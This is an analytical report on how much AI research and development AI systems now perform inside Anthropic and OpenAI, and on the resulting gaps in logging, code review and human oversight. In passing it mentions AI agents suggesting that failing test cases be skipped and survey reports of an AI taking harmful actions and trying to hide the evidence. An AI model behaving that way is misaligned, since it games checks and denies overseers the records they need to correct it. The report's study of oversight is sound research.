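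That minimum depends heavily on the attribution gaps. If AI's true share of merged code is 88%, as in the earlier rough calculation, the minimum falls from 56% to about 19%. The leaders' "90% or more" is also an estimate, and a higher overall share would raise the minimum again. The published figures are therefore compatible with either a large or a fairly modest amount of AI-written code that never reaches the shared codebase.

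### What it means for Claude to lead

The share of code that AI writes doesn't cover other research work, such as choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting results. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on this wider work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company wants to show the public how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%.

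Both words come from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found its entry for computer researchers far too vague and drew up a list of more than sixty tasks in frontier AI research. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch's staff rated how far current AI automates each task:

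- 0, not used: AI contributes nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is occasionally handy for looking something up, brainstorming or tidying a text.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large pieces of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together.
- 4, leads: AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results.
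- 5, autonomous: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The important change for oversight is that a person reviews everything at level 2 but supervises and approves at level 4. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do the level 4 job without understanding the work. They cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who wrote in July that Anthropic was on step 3 of his own scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, people intervene only when something seems wrong. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

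In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of an AI-led research project. A group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Checking how they did it would mean going through those 800 hours of work. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

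### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. None of the work reached level 5. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

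A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings wouldn't change the general picture, but the exact number is less reliable. Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the line between collaborating and leading depends on how closely a person directed the work, which a Slack thread may not show. A Claude judge might also give Claude too much or too little credit. The percentage also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude leads hundreds of short chores and few long projects, its share of the tasks will be much larger than its share of the research.

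A more basic limitation is that Anthropic took the tasks from written traces, so the sample excludes any task that left none. The index may be a good guide to how AI contributes to recorded work, but it can't measure how much work went unrecorded.

As Claude moves from assisting to leading, more of its work may end up in logs, even as people read less of it. An agent that leads a task usually works for hours inside the company's own tools, where logging is easy. A researcher who wants only a little advice, which is level 1 or 2 on the scale, can ask an assistant almost anywhere.

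### OpenAI's count of agents' working days

OpenAI published figures of a different kind in *Research acceleration* (2026), released on September 6. The company announced in the post that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) called the post's picture of automation inside the company "unusually granular".

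By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. With a workday set at eight hours, agents ran for nearly 25 hours in total for each day a person worked. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. Running time is a poor measure of how much agents achieved, since an agent may finish a week's worth of human work in an hour or spend the hour on a dead end. It is a better measure of how much there is to oversee, because a person who spent the whole workday watching one agent at a time would see only about a third of those 25 hours.

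The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch's six phases. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But the company counted tokens, and advice to abandon a line of research may take one sentence where a script takes thousands of tokens. The count also covers only coding agents, so it leaves out planning that researchers do with an ordinary chat assistant.

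Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest available proxy for whether staff understand the work, though a weak one. A researcher may interrupt an agent because she has read its code and found a mistake, or because the program crashed.

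OpenAI notes in the appendix that its figures on coding agents cover "most, but not all, usage" because its researchers' tools change so quickly. "Most" could mean 95% or 60%. The missing use may still be logged somewhere, for instance if a new tool keeps its own records that nobody has yet connected to the company's statistics. But if OpenAI can't easily count all of this use, it may also have trouble monitoring all of it.

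AI has also taken over conversations that used to leave a record. OpenAI's researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Fewer people come to the sessions that several teams held to help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. When a researcher asked a question in a shared channel, colleagues could find the problem, the answer and the names of the people involved. An exchange with an agent stays in the researcher's session. Similarly, an Anthropic employee says in the company's essay that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that Claude has replaced many of them.

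### How much faster research goes

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI makes its research significantly faster but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga. The gain can be modest even if AI leads a quarter of the work and writes most of the code, because people still have to make decisions, check results and wait for computing power.

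In its Risk Report covering February to July 2026, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One difficulty is that models now score so close to the maximum on the company's best tests of research tasks that the tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on evidence of what AI does in its researchers' daily work, and that evidence is incomplete if some of this use goes unrecorded.

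Outsiders have begun to examine this evidence, but they can't publish much of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

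## What usage records from coding tools show

Coding tools automatically collect data about how people use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies based on these records, including records of their own researchers' sessions. For open-source AI projects, anyone can read the code history and reviews. These sources show in detail what people delegate to coding agents, but they can't measure use that left no record.

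### How a usage-record study works

Tools such as Claude Code automatically record simple facts about every session, like whether it added or deleted lines of code. The transcript contains the rest, including what the person asked for and what the agent tried. Companies have too many transcripts for people to read, and many contain private material. Researchers therefore have an AI model answer the same questions about each transcript in a sample, such as the type and difficulty of the task, and they see only the totals.

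If a researcher spends an hour with an agent finding out why an evaluation script keeps crashing, the model might label the session as fixing broken code, with a difficulty of 3 out of 5. The published study then counts one more session in its "fixing" category, but doesn't include her name, her script, or the agent's suggestion, halfway through, that she skip the failing cases.

The results depend on the accuracy of the model's labels. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the automatic data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues compared OpenAI's workers with outside users of Codex, and checked the model's labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. The model classified more than 90% of engineers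 as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

Those labels are easier to check because they can be compared with an outside fact. Labels for difficulty and success are harder to verify. Anthropic reports that its labels agree with those of a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", but two models can make the same mistake, and the company thinks some sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes when it calculated how often agents succeed at its researchers' tasks. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, the true success rate is lower than the calculated one.

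Sorting transcripts by task is also different from monitoring them, since a model can count how many of 200,000 transcripts involve debugging without checking any for sabotage. The studies offer a little indirect evidence about logging. Anthropic's researchers compared sessions from February and August 2025, so the company had presumably kept at least a sample of the February transcripts for about six months, much longer than Coder's gateway keeps records by default.

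A study of one tool misses whatever people do in others, which matters because people use different tools for different things. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that what people get from a session depends heavily on the product. Its chat app and Cowork, a tool for office tasks, provide more explanations than Claude Code does. If a researcher works out an experiment in a chat window and then has Claude Code build it, the Claude Code records will make it look as if she did all the planning herself. The company may still have a record of the chat, even though the study doesn't include it.

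### Anthropic's staff in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). It also had a model analyse 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 | 21.2 |
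| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of use for building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of use for code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

On the difficulty scale, a 5 means work that would take an expert weeks or months. Tasks averaging 3.2 included fixing Python module import errors, and tasks averaging 3.8 included building caching systems.

Anthropic describes the change as harder work with "less oversight", and the figures are consistent with that. People typed about two fewer messages per session, while the agent's longest run of actions more than doubled. But a researcher can also supervise an agent by reading its actions as they appear, and if they find nothing wrong and type nothing, the transcript doesn't show that they were watching.

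The shares also don't measure how much work people did, because Anthropic sampled the two periods in proportion. If the total number of sessions tripled, a task whose share halved would still have had 50% more sessions.

Differences between teams matter for oversight of AI research. The pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, spent 54.6% of its Claude Code use on building new features, and much of this was running extra experiments, whose code may never be merged. The security team used Claude Code mainly to understand code (48.9%), especially the security implications of different parts of the codebase. If Claude wrongly told a security engineer that a function was safe, the transcript might be the only record of the error, with no code change for anyone to review. The alignment and safety team did more web-interface work than most teams (7.5%), often to make charts of its data.

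In the survey, employees estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a light check.

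These estimates have weaknesses, most of which Anthropic lists itself. Sixty-eight respondents answered posts on Slack and 64 were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with a request for the employee's name, which may have discouraged people from criticising the company's main product. Employees then estimate what percentage of their work involved "Claude/other AI tools" a year earlier, choosing from bands of 20 percentage points, so the published 28% rests on coarse guesses from memory. The question also covers rival products, although Anthropic reports the answers as use of Claude.

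The respondents reported that Claude Code made up the majority of their AI use, which is why Anthropic chose to analyse its transcripts. A majority could be 95% or 55%, so the transcripts may have left out up to nearly half of these employees' AI use.

In interviews, employees said they delegated tasks that were easy to check, dull or self-contained, and ones where code quality didn't matter much. One said that "throwaway debug[ging] or research code" went straight to Claude. Delegating throwaway scripts makes sense for productivity because nobody has to maintain them, but they also tend to escape code review, which is a concern for oversight.

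Several interviewees also feared losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see the problem. Others were less concerned. One thought the skills would come back if needed, and some deliberately practised without AI.

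### How quickly the figures have aged

Anthropic's study describes staff working with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and its numbers are now old. In interviews, staff consistently said they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The survey finding most likely to be out of date is that most people could fully delegate little of their work.

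OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in the company's research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, the largest rise in any department. Across the company, the top 1% of daily users regularly had agents do more than 60 hours of work in a day. Even if the agents ran around the clock, at least three would have to run at once for part of the day.

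Johnston and colleagues found that, by 11 June, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. Token shares overstate Codex's share of sessions, because agents produce far more text than chats do. If an average agent session produced 50 times as many tokens as an average chat, a share of 99.8% would mean that about one session in 11 was still a chat. If it produced 499 times as many, half the sessions would be chats.

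Heavy users also dominate the total. OpenAI puts Codex's share for its average worker at more than 85%, which leaves room for a fair amount of ChatGPT use. Both figures cover only these two products, so they exclude researchers' scripts that call a model directly and assistants made by rivals.

### Who makes the decisions in a session

Anthropic's 2026 study is much larger than the company's staff study and covers users generally. It uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In 56% of sessions, people used the tool to write, fix or test code or to direct other agents. Operating software made up 17% of sessions, planning or exploring 14%, and analysing data or writing prose 13%. Over the seven months, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent analysing data or writing prose roughly doubled to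 20%.

For oversight, the most useful finding concerns decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. (The staff study's figure of 21 is for the longest run in each session, so the two aren't comparable.)

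A researcher who keeps careful notes of her own decisions would record most of the plan but little of how Claude carried it out. For example, she might decide to remove duplicates from a dataset, and Claude might then treat two versions of a document with different dates as duplicates and drop the newer one. If she kept the code, it would show this rule, but only the transcript would show whether she had ever discussed it.

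This division of labour probably carries over to AI researchers, who may leave even more to Claude per instruction. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Much of that difference comes from the kind of work experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, each step up its five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 41% and 63% more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

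The success rates are a poorer guide. Sessions with novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged it favourably and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or code the user had committed. That standard is reasonable for a website, but it would also count a session that produced a research script which passed all its tests and still measured the wrong thing.

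Coding tool users in general also differ from researchers at AI developers. Anthropic sorted users into 23 broad occupational groups, which put AI researchers in the same group as web developers. Staff at AI developers are also far more likely than other people to use agents. Johnston and colleagues found that almost all active OpenAI workers used Codex each week, while only 17.3% of active users at other organisations and fewer than 1% of individuals used it over a 28-day period. OpenAI's workers have no limits on how much AI they use, and many help build these systems.

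The study also excludes use without a person at the keyboard, such as an agent that a script starts overnight. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority. The share is likely to be larger inside an AI developer that is moving towards having Claude start most of its agents. The company may log these sessions, but a study of interactive use leaves out the work people are least likely to be watching.

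### Code review in open-source AI projects

Companies rarely let outsiders see how closely their engineers check AI's work, but open-source projects review code in public. This allowed Bodkin and colleagues to study 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They included all public repositories from the 179 organisations that were AI developers, and only the AI projects from the other 45, which were larger organisations with some prominent AI work. They drew the organisations from five outside lists and a short one of their own, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

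Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code a person submitted per quarter rose by 183%. It rose by 202% among those with detectable AI use and by 132% among those without.

The increase in the second group is hard to explain unless some of its members used AI undetected, although people who stay active in a project for over two years may also take on more work. Bodkin and colleagues looked for labels that some tools attach to code, accounts of known agents, and telltale names on branches (separate working copies of the code). They found signs of AI in 17% of the changes that people submitted in the second quarter of 2026. They call this a minimum, since the command-line version of Codex adds no label by default, and a common way of combining changes before merging them erases the labels that other tools add. They also left out organisations where AI use was almost entirely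 invisible, and including them would have made the share of changes with labels even smaller.

The two measures of review quality were the share of merged changes reviewed by a person other than the author and the number of comments human reviewers left per 1,000 lines of code.

| Source of the change | Reviewed by a person, March 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
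|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78% | 79% | 3.90 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 48% | 20% | 1.35 | 0.80 |

People still review roughly four in five changes that show no sign of AI. The review rate is usually lower for changes with detected AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. A few projects with many changes probably account for the gap.

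The fall in comments is larger, and Bodkin and colleagues think it suggests reduced attention. In their data, the average reviewed change without detected AI use had about 371 lines and 1.45 comments in March 2024, and about 603 lines and 1.10 comments in June 2026. Comments fell by 24% per change and 53% per line, so the growing size of changes explains more of the per-line decline than the drop in comments per change does. Changes with detected AI use were larger still, at about 772 lines, and had 1.11 comments, so reviewers seem to comment about as much on a change whether or not AI use is detected.

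A project whose members write twice as much code and comment less on each change has lost some of the evidence that anyone understood the code. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less reading, since a reviewer may study 600 lines and approve them without commenting, and AI reviewers may now be catching the small mistakes that people used to point out.

The very high-volume accounts are 42 "fleet operators", each of which had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter, typically with automated tools. In June 2026 they produced 15% of all merged changes but about 39% of those that no other person had reviewed. Their review rate fell much less in projects active throughout the study, from 49% to 44%, although it dipped to around 30% early in 2026 before recovering. Most of the overall drop therefore comes from newer or less consistently active projects. Bodkin and colleagues defined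 these accounts by volume alone and draw no conclusion about their use of AI, so the figures show what happens to review when one account submits a lot of code, whether or not AI wrote it.

Frontier developers might do better than this, since they can require a review before anyone merges code, or worse, since their agents produce more code. The open-source figures don't show which is the case.

### Finding the use that a tool misses

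A coding tool's records show how many sessions people held in that tool but not how many they held elsewhere, so the records can't establish what share of AI use happens outside it. If Claude Code records 8,000 sessions from a research team in a month, the team may have held 8,000 sessions in total or 16,000. A larger sample of the records or a better classifier would not help determine the total. A rise in recorded sessions may mean that people are using AI more or that they have moved existing use into the tool.

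Anthropic compared its 2025 survey with its Claude Code records and found that the mix of tasks roughly agreed, which is some evidence that the labels were sensible. But the agreement doesn't show how much work the records miss, because the two would also agree if people did the same mix of tasks in unrecorded tools. Subtracting the records from the survey's 59% wouldn't show this either, because employees estimated a share of their work and the records count sessions.

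The missing number has to come from a source independent of the tool. Bodkin and colleagues list options for tracking AI use on a researcher's own machine. One of them, software that estimates whether AI wrote something, would miss a conversation that produced no text or code to inspect.

A company could use a small audit to estimate how much AI use is missing from its records. It could pick researchers at random, ask each one about the last time they used AI for work, and look for that session in the records. If it found 85 of 100 sessions, it would estimate that about 15% of use is unrecorded, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The true share would probably be higher, because some people wouldn't admit to using a personal account against the rules.

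A company that runs its own models could also compare the number of tokens its servers generate for employees with the number in stored transcripts. If the servers generated 100 billion tokens in a month and the transcripts contained 92 billion, then 8% of the output came from sessions whose text the company had not kept. This comparison would detect scripts that bypass the usual tools, but not the use of a rival's assistant or of a personal account on the company's own chatbot, which looks the same as any other customer's account.

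AI use also leaves traces in other people's records, which are less precise but harder to avoid. Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests in an internal help channel, and the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people, so many had presumably gone to AI. The drop in posts would look the same whichever assistant the researchers used, and whether or not it kept a transcript.

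## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about reliance on AI

When a session leaves no transcript, often only the researcher who used the AI can say what it contributed. Her account is useful only if she understood the work when she accepted it and can judge how much she relied on AI. Several studies are relevant to these two questions, although most were designed to measure how much AI speeds up research.

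### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The main reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers described tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026, post about its later work). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points (METR 2026, report on a separate survey), which implies they thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

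The tools in that trial are long out of date, and 16 people is a small sample. But the misperception still matters because companies keep asking their staff much the same question.

Developers find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI because they have to imagine doing it that way. To report whether they used an assistant yesterday, and which one, they only have to remember. The trial casts doubt on their time estimates but provides little evidence about the accuracy of their memories of use, which a survey of unrecorded use would rely on.

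METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger.

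These refusals are better evidence of reliance than most survey answers, because people gave up paid work. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals, and a developer who hates working without AI may still be able to do it.

Some developers in the second trial found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. Developers who can't say how long they spent on a task are unlikely to remember much of what the agent did.

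Neither trial could measure unrecorded use inside AI developers. METR assigned the use of AI itself, and the participants were working on open-source projects.

### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them. Staff in its 2025 study reported a 50% productivity gain. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, technical staff compared their productivity using the model with their productivity without any AI. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, the technical and safety document that accompanies it, that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around four times the productivity without AI. (A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers, so that 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5.) METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

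Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic has published almost nothing about the survey, including what it meant by productivity. The figure could mean at least three things:

- AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast without it, in meetings and in thought as well as at the keyboard.
- Without AI, the company would need four times as many similar people.
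- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last is a much weaker claim than the first, since people do some work, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, only because AI has made it easy. Redwood guesses about 1.55 times for the first meaning, and suspects that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

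In METR's survey, the reported benefit of AI depended heavily on how the question was worded. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers answered several versions of a question about how much AI improved their work. The median answer was a threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4 to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the phrasing. The same people could therefore report a gain of 40% or 200% for the same month. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the sample may not be typical.

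METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the error that the 2025 trial exposed, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

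METR's respondents also described how they review AI's work, what permissions they give it, and cases where an AI took harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence. These answers are more relevant to oversight, but METR hadn't analysed them when it published. People may report on these topics more reliably than they estimate their own productivity, because the questions are about things that happened.

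Staff at Anthropic report a fourfold productivity gain, but the company estimates that its overall research progress has less than doubled in speed. It estimates that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold.

Redwood thinks that making labour about five times as productive would be enough to double the pace of AI progress. In its rough model, the speed of algorithmic research equals labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. If labour becomes four times as productive and computing power stays the same, algorithmic research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. But it considers labour exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 plausible, and these would make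 overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic calls a doubling of the pace "dramatic acceleration", so a fourfold productivity gain could fall on either side of that threshold.

Kwa starts from the amount of code that Anthropic merges instead of staff opinion. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when agents write most of it.

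### Claims that shrank on inspection

The system card also reports that, in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

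In this case, staff at an AI developer gave AI too much credit. The company admits that it checked only claims in the model's favour, so it would have missed any case where a researcher took an idea from an assistant and later remembered it as her own.

Reconstructing such a timeline requires evidence of who suggested what and when. If the decisive exchange had happened in an unlogged chat, the first impression might well have gone uncorrected.

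### Sixteen employees as safety evidence

Anthropic has used staff opinion to assess catastrophic risk as well as to estimate productivity. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, because the model could not replace even entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were already too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

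METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several faults with the survey. The survey's most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely".

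The form's wording may also have made respondents more likely to understate the model's capabilities. They first read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only shift the result toward lower risk. The original version of the review also objected to Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold,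 because one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treats this as a miscount.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. So the conclusion was probably right, but the survey did little to support it.

About two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people on Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not do so.

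These surveys concern what a model can do, so they don't show where people use it or whether anyone keeps a record. They do suggest that an employer's survey of unrecorded use might get unreliable answers. If the title of a form and a follow-up message can change people's opinions of a model, the same people may be even less frank with their employer about a chatbot they weren't supposed to use.

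### What researchers told interviewers

An outside interviewer who promises anonymity may get franker answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

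The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what milestones would signal a rapid change, and whether companies would release the models capable of this or keep them for themselves. They also asked about risks, ways to reduce them, and "red lines" that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. None of the listed questions was about how the researchers used AI in their own work.

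Bodkin and colleagues read one of the study's charts as showing that 14 of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. According to the study's abstract, 20 of 25 identified it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The two counts probably reflect different ways of sorting the answers, since Claude classified the transcripts for the charts, while the lead author alone identified the broader themes. Similarly, the abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research models to themselves, but the chart on that subject shows that half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this. All these counts are therefore approximate. The sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously, since ten of them came through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme.

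One non-profit researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought internal-only deployment was a big risk factor because "there's just less information". A professor predicted that once AI could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. If he is right, human review would be one of the first things companies cut. Interviewees were more enthusiastic about transparency than about fixed red lines, which some thought companies could easily outgrow or evade.

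People close to the work expected more of it to move out of public view. The interviews can't show whether the companies track it. But interviews would suit that question well, because an employee who wouldn't tell her manager about a personal account might tell an outsider who would delete the recording.

### Understanding code that AI wrote

Researchers can't explain work they never understood, however frank they are. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects understanding by having software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without it.

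The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. A control group worked without AI, while the other group had an assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and would write the correct answer if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

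Anthropic reports that people in the study who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

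How they used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to debug or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
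| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the higher scores may reflect better or more curious programmers. Those who handed over all the coding scored 39%, while those who had AI write the code and then asked about it scored 86%. The two groups worked in nearly the same way, and a reviewer might be unable to tell their finished code apart. The follow-up questions that distinguished them were in the conversation with the assistant, so a company that keeps only the code loses its best clue as to whether anyone understood it.

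It is less clear how far the result applies to researchers at AI developers. Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing, so the study can't show whether the gap lasts. A researcher who has worked in the same codebase for three years is not learning it from scratch. But AI encourages people to work outside their specialities, as Anthropic found in its study of its own staff, and even senior people are beginners in those areas.

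*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides larger but weaker evidence, because it followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 without assigning any of them to practise with AI. A practice style that suggests AI use was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. AI developers hire many people like those in the elite group, so the losses among their staff may be smaller than among Shen and Tamkin's junior engineers. However, stronger programmers may also differ from ordinary users in many other ways.

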